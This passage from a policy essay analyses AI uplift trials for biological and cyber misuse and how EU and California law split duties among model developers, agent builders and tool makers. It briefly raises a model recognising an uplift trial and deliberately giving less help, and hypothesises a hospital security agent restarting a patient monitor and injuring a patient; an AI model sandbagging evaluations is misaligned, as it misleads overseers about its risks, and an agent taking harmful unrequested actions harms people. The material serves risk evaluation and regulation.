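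The comparison has limits, some of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. An uplift trial is also only part of a marginal-risk assessment, because it measures how much better people do at a task, while the resulting harm also depends on how many people try and what defences they meet.

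### Early trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports one of the first such trials, for the research organisation RAND. Teams of experts played malicious groups planning a biological attack, some with the internet and others with the internet and a language model (RAND, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, 2024). According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), there were 15 teams, and plans made with and without a model did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). A difference that large would be common even if the models had no effect. But a trial with 15 teams could detect only a very large effect, and the models dated from summer 2023.

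OpenAI ran a larger trial with GPT-4. VentureBeat's *OpenAI study reveals surprising role of AI in future biological threat creation* reports that it involved 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned the people in each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Everyone answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest, because models have improved so much since.

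### Novices in the laboratory

Written plans are weak evidence of how well people can do hands-on work. A researcher on a later trial, writing for METR (2026), explains that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether that ability would help a novice do the work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus does not cause disease. The control group had search engines, YouTube, scientific databases and read-only access to forums, but the researchers blocked chatbots and the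 AI summaries in search results. The other group also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group.

Only 4 of 77 people with models (5.2%) and 5 of 76 with only the internet (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. With so few successes, a standard calculation from these counts gives a wide 95% interval for the difference, from about 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better. The trial therefore found no evidence of uplift on its main measure, but it could not rule out an uplift of 5 points or more.

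Hong and colleagues had planned their trial for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models. Outside forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, which were also too high. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey of these forecasters in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. It included 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

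Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in success to more than a doubling, though a benefit is more likely than not. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers chose it only after seeing how few people had succeeded.

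The logs contain some possible reasons why the models did not help more. The models gave participants usable instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Four in ten members of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, so some may have missed help the models could have given.

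### Novices at a computer

A second study found far more uplift with models of the same generation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who could program, worked either with AI or without it throughout. The control group could search the web but had to avoid language models and Google's AI summaries. The AI group could use models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, as well as Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports.

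Accuracy was roughly three and a half times as high with AI, rising from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, since multiplying odds of 5 to 95 by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18%. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 27.7%, against 5.1% for the control group and 22.2% for experts who had the internet but no AI.

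The exception was a long virology design task, where the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. The researchers gave every participant the published paper that described the method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the advantage of having AI, since nobody had to find the paper. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the task had other problems, including a missing section in the participants' instructions. If it is right, giving both groups a single document was enough to eliminate the uplift.

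The two studies probably reached different results because one tested hands-on work and the other tested reading, reasoning and programming. That would also explain why very good scores on written tests did not carry over to the laboratory. Someone trying to make a weapon would need both kinds of skill, so the different results do not mean that one study is right about the danger and the other wrong.

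Models working alone often beat novices who had the same models to help them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. An uplift trial measures what a particular kind of person can do with a system, and a novice may achieve much less with the system than it can alone. For tasks that an agent can complete by itself, a small uplift among novices can therefore be a misleading sign of safety.

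Trials of individuals can also miss what groups could do. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that compared participants using a reasoning model with a control group that had only internet access. It points out that some threats come from groups and institutions, whose members can divide the work.

### Developers' own trials

AI companies run uplift trials before releasing models. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials with Claude 4 found a notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to give Claude Opus 4 stronger protections. Gupta and colleagues list the uplift as 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. If participants had the same equipment with both models, the gap could reflect a difference between the models or chance, since early trials of this kind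 sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants.

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom work or used to work at Amazon, report a larger trial of a model before its release. Three groups of non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and specialists scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. One group used the model from the start. A second used only the internet, through a traditional search engine. A third started with the search engine and revised its plans with the model the next day.

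Some plans written with the model were rated equivalent to an expert's instructions, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. A system can therefore help people produce expert-level material without adding much to what they could have produced with a search engine. The comparison is harder to interpret for revised plans than for new ones because the group without the model did not return on the second day. The improvement in the revised plans therefore reflects both the model and another day's work.

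Newer models may also be harder to test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that a model may recognise an uplift trial and give less help than it could. This could explain a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's results, but the dip might also be real.

### What each group has to work with

In all these trials, the researchers chose what to give each group, and those choices affect whether the result applies to a model or a system.

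| Trial | Control group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Internet | Internet and a language model |
| OpenAI | Internet | Internet and GPT-4 |
| Hong and colleagues | Internet, with AI tools and AI summaries blocked | The same internet access and models from three companies, without safety classifiers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Web search without AI summaries | Several models, including one that searches the web and writes reports |
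| Gupta and colleagues | Traditional search engine | The model under test |

If the AI group's model can search the web, the trial tests a tool-equipped system. Giving both groups a search engine does not fully isolate the model's contribution. A model that searches for itself can read dozens of pages in the time a person takes to read one, so part of the uplift comes from connecting the model to the search engine. To find out how much, researchers would need another group whose model cannot search. Zhang and colleagues did not have such a group, so their result measures the combined effect of the models and the search tool.

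A control group with normal internet access already has some AI help, because search engines now return answers written by language models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, warns about this and about participants who use chatbots at home. As an invented example, suppose 6% of people succeed without AI and 16% succeed with it. If AI answers in search results give 40% of the control group the full benefit, the group's success rate rises to 10%, and the measured uplift falls from 10 percentage points to 6.

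Researchers can block AI answers, as Hong and colleagues did. Only four of their 76 control participants admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding those four did not change the conclusions. But blocking makes the control group less like real people, who will see AI answers whenever they search. A trial that blocks AI answers measures what AI adds to an internet without AI, while a trial with normal search measures what one more AI system adds to the internet people have. The difference between the two results will grow as search engines use more AI.

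Specialist software is the clearest case of a tool's benefit being wrongly credited to the model. If only the AI group has a protein design program, for example, any benefit from the program looks like uplift from the model. *BioTIER* (2026) mentions a benchmark, ABLE, that already tests how well language models use protein design tools.

A trial without specialist tools has the reverse limitation. Hong and colleagues caution that their estimates may not apply once people add scaffolds and tools, such as software that automates laboratory work. Their result is much weaker evidence about what mid-2025 models could do in a purpose-built system than about what novices could do with the same weights through ordinary interfaces.

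### Should the baseline include earlier AI?

Gupta and colleagues define material uplift as an increase over what people could achieve with other publicly available research or tools. Those tools now include many AI systems, but the control group in their trial had a traditional search engine. Giving the control group those systems would be more realistic, but the baseline would then rise with each release.

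Suppose that 6% of people can complete a dangerous task without AI, that each new model raises the success rate by 4 percentage points, and that the limit on an increase is 5 points. Every release passes when the developer compares it with the one before, but after five releases the success rate is 26%, which is 20 points above where it began. A developer could also stay within the limit by dividing one large improvement into several small ones.

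A fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, prevents this, but comparing against it can attribute existing risks to a new model. With the same numbers, the second release raises the success rate to 14%, which is 8 points above the fixed baseline, so it fails. If a rival then publishes an equally good model, that model also fails, although withholding it would make nobody safer because people who have the second model can already do the same things.

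Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial comparing Beam, the company's first open model, with Kimi K3, an open model from another developer. To judge the marginal risk of publishing Beam's weights, the company gave ten people Beam and ten others Kimi K3. The median score was zero in both groups, and the difference between the groups' scores was not statistically significant. The task may have been too hard for at least half of each group, in which case the trial could reveal little about any difference between the models. Even a precise result would not have shown how much either model adds to an internet search.

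Kimi K3 is still a sensible comparator for Reflection's own decision. The baseline should include whatever would remain available if Reflection decided the other way, and Kimi K3 would because nobody can recall its weights. A developer could withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, so such a model should not automatically count as a permanent part of the baseline.

A government writing rules for every developer can influence the whole series of releases, so the total rise matters to it as well as each step. It could limit both, measuring the total against a fixed baseline and each release against a moving one. This would stop small steps from adding up unnoticed, but early developers might use most of the allowance and leave little for later ones.

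### Testing the model and tool separately

The baseline also has to account for tools. A trial with two groups may not be enough, as an invented example shows. A regulator will accept an AI product if it raises the success rate at a dangerous task by no more than 5 percentage points over internet access alone.

| | Without the specialist tool | With the specialist tool |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | 6% | 8% |
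| Internet and model | 7% | 15% |

The model alone adds 1 point and the tool alone adds 2, so each passes. Together they add 9, and the combination fails. If their effects simply added up, the success rate with both would be 9%. The other 6 points come from using them together, which statisticians call an interaction:

(15 − 8) − (7 − 6) = 6 points

An interaction like this is quite plausible. A specialist tool may be of little use to a novice who doesn't know what to enter or how to read the results. A model can explain both or operate the tool itself, but it may not be able to do the calculation without the tool.

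With two groups, researchers would see only part of this. Depending on what they gave each group, they could report three different figures as the uplift from "AI":

| Control group | AI group | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Internet and model | 1 point |
| Internet and tool | Internet, tool and model | 7 points |
| Internet | Internet, tool and model | 9 points |

All three are correct, but they support different decisions. A developer whose users cannot get the tool would be reassured by the first. If anyone can download the tool, it belongs in the baseline for a decision about releasing the model, and the relevant figure is 7. The 9-point figure is right for a company that plans to sell the model and tool together, but attributing all 9 points to the weights would be a mistake.

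A trial with all four groups would measure how much each part adds with and without the other, and would predict the effect of restricting either one. In this example, removing the model lowers the success rate from 15% to 8%, and removing the tool lowers it to 7%, so either restriction would bring the rate back within the limit. If novices with the tool alone had succeeded 14% of the time, restricting the model would have made almost no difference. The trial would not show who should impose the restriction, because that depends on who can do so and what the drawbacks would be.

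The main obstacle is sample size. Researchers would need about 700 people in each group, or 2,800 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 6-point interaction at the usual 5% significance level. Hong and colleagues had 153. Even telling 15% from 6% would take about 180 people per group. Computer-based tasks cost less than laboratory work, and scoring each step rather than only final success yields more information from each person. Researchers could also start with two groups, one with only the internet and one with both the model and the tool, and add the other two if the combination exceeds the limit. If the combination clearly stays within the limit, the model and the tool probably do too when used separately, unless one makes the other less useful.

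## What do current laws attach duties to?

Legislators have to decide which company must act, usually before anyone has run a four-group trial that could show whether restricting the model or the tool would reduce a danger. The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to companies that provide models, companies that provide systems and organisations that use them. US state laws on frontier AI place their duties on the companies that train the largest models. Under both sets of laws, a tool can affect how a model is treated, but the company that made the tool has few duties or none.

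### The EU's three roles

The EU AI Act treats a model as a component of an AI system. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". A model becomes part of a system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. The European Commission quotes the recital when it explains the difference between models and systems.

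A provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, as a bank or hospital might. Someone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer.

| Role | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, inform firms that build on it and respect copyright. If the model poses systemic risk, also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it. | Since August 2025 for new models |
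| Provider of a system | Avoid prohibited practices and tell people when they are dealing with AI. If the system is high-risk, also manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and register it. | Most prohibitions since February 2025, transparency since August 2026, high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer | Avoid prohibited practices and disclose some AI-generated content. If the system is high-risk, also monitor it and keep its logs. | The same dates |

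"High-risk" here covers AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, and AI intended for use in eight listed areas, which include hiring, education and law enforcement. The category depends on what a system is for, so a program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if it runs on a weak model. The ability to attack computers or help make weapons is not on the list and does not by itself make a system high-risk. When the Commission proposed the law, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

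The Act therefore deals with dangerous capability mainly through the provider of the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act's most demanding rules against misuse fall on providers of models with systemic risk. Firms closer to the user have only general duties on robustness, cybersecurity and risk management, and only if their system is high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues are particularly concerned that deployers have light duties, even though they choose an agent's tools and permissions and may have the most control over what it does.

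Classification is also uncertain for systems that can do many things. In one expert study of 106 uses of AI, nearly 40% did not fit clearly into a risk category. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant documents. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the other documents showed that high-risk uses were feasible and foreseeable. If the final guidelines keep this approach, providers of many general-purpose agents will have system-level duties they did not expect.

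### A ban that depends on safeguards

One recent addition to the Act applies more directly to the system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, adding a ban on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

A provider breaks the rule by marketing a system intended to make the forbidden material. It also breaks the rule if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, the ban should not stop providers from developing the underlying technical capability. Two companies could therefore build image generators on the same weights, and only the one without adequate filters would break the rule. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system to make the forbidden material.

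The list of possible safeguards includes some for the model, such as cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, and some for the system, such as filtering outputs and detecting abuse. The preamble also allows for differences in how providers release their systems, since a company can do much less to correct misuse of a system it has published openly than of one it runs on its own platform.

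This approach suits cases where the output itself is the harm, because a provider can test whether its product makes a forbidden image. It would be harder to apply to hacking, because the same command can be part of an authorised security test or a crime, and a filter often cannot distinguish the two from the text alone.

### How tools count in Annex XIII

Under the Act, a general-purpose model's tools matter when the Commission decides which models pose systemic risk. A model can enter this category by passing the training-compute threshold, or the Commission can designate it individually. The European Commission's *Recital 111* allows designation only if the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those the threshold is meant to catch.

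The designation criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the training data and compute, the kinds of input and output, and the numbers of business and individual users. Point (e) covers what the model can do, including its test results, its level of autonomy, how well it scales and "the tools it has access to". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation.

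Suppose a developer trains a model with half the threshold compute and releases it with a browser and a terminal, and testers find that it can carry out serious attacks. The compute presumption does not apply, but the Commission can take the tools into account and designate the model anyway. The developer then has to evaluate and reduce systemic risks as if the model had passed the threshold. The Commission's power to designate such models partly makes up for the main weakness of a compute threshold.

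Annex XIII does not specify which tools count. The wording fits tools that the model's provider has connected or supports, but it is much less clear whether it covers a toolkit that an unrelated firm publishes a year later. If the annex covered every tool anyone could connect, releasing one good toolkit might qualify dozens of small models at once. If it covered only the provider's own tools, a developer could release the weights without tools and let others connect them.

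A designation also imposes duties only on the model's provider. Incalmo, the toolkit for network attacks, had successes with all ten models its researchers tried. If the Commission designated one of those models because of Incalmo, the model's provider could not withdraw the toolkit, and an attacker could switch to another of the ten. Designation is more useful when the model contributes something hard to replace.

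The Act's definitions are also harder to apply to supplied capability than to elicited capability. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and that systemic risks are risks that stem from high-impact capabilities. Elicited capability fits these definitions well because the ability is in the model. With supplied capability, a provider could argue that a danger stems from the toolkit's procedures and not from a modest model that merely runs them. The Commission could answer that the standard in Recital 111 includes a model's impact as well as its capabilities.

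Specialist models may not count as general-purpose models. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that even a frontier model could in principle be too narrow to qualify. A protein design model that a chatbot uses as a tool might be an example. If so, its maker would have none of the duties of a general-purpose model provider, and the model would matter legally only as a tool available to the chatbot.

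### An agent built on another firm's model

Suppose a start-up rents access to a large developer's model, writes the scaffold, connects a third company's vulnerability scanner and sells the result as a security agent. A hospital buys the agent to look for weaknesses in its own network.

In November 2025, the EU lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky asked the European Commission to clarify how the Act applies to AI agents, warning that its definition of a system might not capture an agent's autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The Commission now takes the view that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also be a system, because it usually has some kind of interface. In that case, the rules for both models and systems apply. The Commission says "typically" because "agent" has no legal definition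 and people use the term for different things.

The duties in the example would probably fall as follows.

| Company | Role in the Act | What it has to do about dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Provider of a general-purpose model, here one with systemic risk | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from use in agents |
| Start-up | Provider of a system | Very little specific to hacking |
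| Maker of the scanner | None | Nothing |
| Hospital | Deployer | Very little specific to hacking |

The start-up has not retrained the model, so it does not become the provider of a modified one. Its agent is also unlikely to be high-risk, because searching a hospital's network for weaknesses does not fall within any of the eight areas listed in the AI Act. Critical infrastructure is one of those areas, but it covers safety components, and the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. If a customer used the agent on somebody else's network, criminal law would apply to the customer, but the Act would have required little of the start-up to prevent the misuse.

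The model's developer therefore has to assess the risk of an agent it did not build. It can do part of this by testing the model with tools and scaffolds, as the EU's Code of Practice calls for. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only with a particular scaffold, set of tools and working environment. They accept that some protections still belong with the model. For example, training it not to produce prohibited content is more reliable than asking every downstream developer to filter it out.

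### When a customer changes the purpose

Article 25 of the Act moves the provider's duties to another firm in some cases. Suppose a company sells a general office agent and excludes its use in hiring, but an employer adapts it to rank job applicants. The employer has changed the system's purpose and made it high-risk, so the law treats the employer as its provider, with all a provider's duties. The company that sold the agent is no longer the provider of that specific system.

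The employer may know very little about how the agent works, so the original provider normally has to cooperate. According to the amended text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the Digital Omnibus specified that this includes supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving targeted technical access, for instance for testing.

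But the original provider has no duty to cooperate if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The company in the example has excluded only hiring, so it might still have to help, whereas a company that excluded every high-risk use would not. Customers who ignore such an exclusion will have the provider's duties without a right to the original provider's help. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a clear exclusion of this sort also helps keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category, which gives providers a second reason to write one.

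A new tool can also transfer duties if the system is already high-risk. Under Article 25, whoever makes a substantial modification to such a system becomes its provider. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan for, and that affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which it was assessed. Giving an agent that screens applicants access to a database of social media posts could well qualify. Adding a tool is more likely to transfer duties under the rules for systems than under the rules for models, where the Commission looks for a large amount of additional training. However, giving the ordinary office agent attack tools would make it far more dangerous without triggering Article 25, since hacking is not a listed high-risk use.

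Article 25 treats firms that build directly on a model differently from firms that adapt a finished system, because the duty to cooperate applies to the original provider of a system. If the employer had rented a bare model and built its own hiring agent, the model's developer would owe it the information that every general-purpose model provider must give to firms that build on its model. That information must enable a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this duty too vague, because a developer could describe a model's strengths in detail and add only a few general warnings, and the Act gives the customer little means of demanding more.

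The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with whoever supplies its models, tools, services or components, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. This is the closest the Act comes to a duty on tool makers, and it has three limits. It applies only to high-risk systems, so the maker of the scanner in the hospital's agent would not need such an agreement. It exempts tools released to the public under a free and open-source licence, but not general-purpose models. And it leaves the parties to negotiate the terms, though the EU's AI Office may write voluntary template terms. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that such contracts will produce enough information and cooperation. They describe third-party tool makers as outside the Act's core categories, even though tools are central to what agents can do.

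### When one firm provides both

A company that trains a model and sells an agent built on it has the duties of both a model provider and a system provider. It cannot avoid the duties on models by keeping the weights private, because Recital 97 treats the model as being on the market once the company offers a system that contains it. The company mostly doesn't need to get information from a supplier, since it can inspect the model, the scaffold and the logs itself.

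The European Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. National authorities generally supervise systems. When unrelated firms provide the model and the system, the AI Office therefore supervises the model and a national authority supervises the system. If the same provider makes both, the AI Office supervises both.

The Digital Omnibus extended this arrangement to companies in the same corporate group. Before July 2026, a group might have argued that its model and its agent had different providers because two subsidiaries made them. According to the European Union, the AI Office now has exclusive competence over systems built on a model from the same group, and over deployers within that group. National authorities still supervise other deployers, and there are exceptions, such as sectors that a specialist regulator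 already oversees. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system the office supervises, the office has four months to say whether it will.

A single supervisor could follow a dangerous capability from the weights through the scaffold to the finished product. The hospital's security agent would not have a single supervisor, because the start-up and the model's developer are unrelated. Two agents with the same weights and tools can therefore have different supervisors just because of who owns the firms. The AI Office may also have too few people for the job. It reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, and only two of its six units work on enforcing the rules on agents.

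Split supervision causes particular trouble after an accident. Providers of high-risk systems, and providers of models with systemic risk, must report serious incidents that have a causal link to their product. Gardhouse and colleagues expect this link to be difficult to establish for incidents involving agents, because harm may result from the model, an outside tool and the deployer's settings together, and each company may hold only part of the evidence. After a serious incident with a high-risk system, the Act explicitly requires the responsible authority to take measures, such as a recall, but it leaves comparable action on a model to the Commission's discretion.

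### Compute and revenue in US state law

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have each enacted a law on frontier AI. California's, in effect since January 2026, applies to a "frontier developer", a person or company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications.

The heavier duties depend on the company's size. A frontier developer whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year has to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the developer must explain how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk and how it protects unreleased model weights. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about each new model and reporting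 critical safety incidents to the state.

New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers by how much they spent on computing. The state later amended the law to follow California's more closely, including its revenue threshold of $500 million. The amended law takes effect in January 2027. It has some requirements of its own, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, while California generally allows 15 days.

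The California and New York laws apply a revenue test to developers, but only to those that have trained a model above the compute threshold. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the laws as moving the trigger for heightened duties from the technical object to the developer, which is right only about the revenue test. A software company with billions in revenue has no duties as a frontier developer if it builds agents solely on other firms' models. Even fine-tuning a frontier model would not normally change this in California, because the definition is based on the computing power that the person or company itself used.

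In the hospital example, California's law would apply to the model's developer if the model was large enough, but not to the start-up, the maker of the scanner or the hospital. If the start-up had chosen a model below the threshold, the law would apply to nobody, whatever the agent could do. Gardhouse and colleagues raise the related objection that a focus on large developers may miss dangerous agents from smaller companies.

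California's law takes some account of systems. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so the definition allows for customers building things with it. Developers can also base the thresholds in their frameworks on tests with tools, but they don't have to, and the leading companies' published thresholds vary in how they treat tools.

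### Two exclusions in California

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of several things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
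- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The first item covers a model that helps a person, and the second covers one that acts largely by itself. A cyberattack in which a skilled person closely directs the model may therefore fall outside the second item. So for hacking, the law mainly covers agents, even though it is triggered by training a model.

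Two exclusions narrow the definition further. One removes risks from information that a model outputs if the same information is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). Uplift trials make the same comparison, but researchers have had to decide for themselves whether the baseline includes other foundation models. The definition excludes them, so a developer cannot excuse the instructions its model gives by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same ones, although it can point to a textbook that does.

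The exclusion has two gaps as a measure of uplift. First, it depends on whether the information is accessible, not whether a novice could find and understand it. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with models did far better on most of the tasks than novices with web search, though much of what the models told them may have been online. A developer could try to invoke the exclusion in such a case, and a regulator could reply that advice fitted to one person's problem is not "substantially similar" to a scattered set of papers. Second, the exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't apply to an attack that an agent carries out, even if the method is in a textbook.

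The other exclusion covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This directly addresses the division between model and tool. If a company's attack software does everything important and the model only writes a summary afterwards, the danger does not count against the model's developer.

### The bill that counted combinations

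An earlier California bill, SB 1047, went further in attributing systems to the companies that trained the underlying models. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered large models and their "derivatives", which included copies of a model combined with other software. Connecting a covered model to a vulnerability scanner would therefore have created a derivative, even without retraining.

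| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Model combined with other software | A derivative, within the scope of the developer's duties | No separate category |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents |
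| Baseline for public information | Sources other than covered models and their derivatives | Sources other than foundation models |
| Combinations excluded if | The model did not materially contribute to the other software's ability to cause the harm | The model did not materially contribute to the harm |

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models and derivatives of them from causing or materially enabling critical harm. A developer could not have defended itself by arguing that its weights were harmless until a customer connected them to something else. The bill would have given the company with the most expertise a strong reason to consider what others might build. It would also have made that company responsible for products it had never seen, which was a large part of why developers who publish their weights objected.

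The two exclusions for combined software are similar but apply different tests. Suppose an attacker connects a frontier model to a toolkit that already contains every procedure needed to break into a network, and the model only decides which to run next. Under SB 1047, the developer could have argued that the toolkit's ability came from the people who wrote it and that the model added nothing to it. Under SB 53, the test is whether the model contributed to the harm, and a model that directed the whole attack seems to have done so. SB 53's exclusion is therefore arguably narrower, although the duties that depend on it are much weaker.

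In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting. Both are arguments for looking beyond a model's size. Yet the law he signed a year later kept the 10²⁶ threshold and dropped the category of derivatives, which ties it more closely to the model than the bill he rejected.

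### What "materially contribute" would require

SB 53 does not define the phrase. The law took effect only in January 2026, so courts have had little time to interpret it. The state's Department of Technology must start recommending updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer by January 2027, but that review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

Before any accident, the phrase affects which risks a large developer's framework has to address. After one, it affects whether the developer has to report what happened. In either case, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer of up to $1 million per violation, which is separate from any compensation for victims.

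A regulator could show that a model contributed at all by comparing the system with and without it. In the invented trial of a model and a specialist tool, adding the model to the tool raised the success rate from 8% to 15%, which looks like a material contribution. If the tool alone had succeeded 14% of the time, the developer would have a good argument that the exclusion applied.

The comparison does not have to assign each part a share of the result, which would be arbitrary for a joint result like Incalmo's. On an ordinary reading, two things can both contribute materially to one result, as a getaway driver and a safe-breaker can in a robbery. A regulator would have to show that the model's contribution was more than trivial, but not that it was larger than the tool's.

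A developer could still dispute whether the regulator should compare the model with no model at all or with the next best model the attacker could have used. Almost any agent's model contributes materially compared with no model, because the scaffold does nothing without one, but many models would contribute very little compared with the next best, as the results with Incalmo suggest. The law's text favours the first comparison because it refers to what the model in question did, not to what another would have done. The exclusion for public information also favours the first comparison, since it does not let a developer rely on information that other foundation models would have provided.

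A simple script might be a fairer replacement than either. If a fixed program could have called the same tools in the same order, the model was doing routine work. If only a strong model could have recovered from errors and chosen the next target, the model contributed substantially. This test comes closest to separating supplied from elicited capability, but few researchers have run the experiment it requires.

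Success rates help assess the risk of a future incident. After an incident, the attorney general would need to know what the model did in that case. Logs might show whether the model found the weakness itself or passed on a scanner's report. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may hold much of this record. If an attacker has downloaded the weights, investigators would depend on what they could recover from the attacker's machines. They could then rerun the attack without the model or without the tool, but this would show only what usually happens, not what happened in the actual incident.

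## Who is liable when a model and its tools cause harm together?

Penalties under California's law go to the state, not to the people an AI system has harmed, so anyone who wants compensation usually has to sue under general tort and product liability law. Suppose the start-up's security agent restarts a patient monitor while looking for weaknesses in the hospital's network, and a patient is injured. The start-up wrote the scaffold, a large developer trained the model and a third company made the vulnerability scanner. Each can blame the others, and the patient knows almost nothing about how the three parts work.

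The patient could claim negligence, meaning that a company failed to take reasonable care. The patient could also claim that a product was defective, which often doesn't require proof of carelessness. A product claim depends heavily on whether the model is a finished product or a component. A company that sells a finished product is generally responsible for all of it, including parts it bought from others, while a company that supplies a component is responsible for the whole only in limited circumstances. The same model can be part of its developer's finished product when the developer runs its own chatbot, and a component of a start-up's product when the start-up rents it for an agent.

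A dangerous capability is not a defect by itself, just as a kitchen knife is not defective because it is sharp. American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The patient would therefore have to show more than the model's ability to restart a machine, for example that there was a practical way to make it check before doing so.

### The American rule on components

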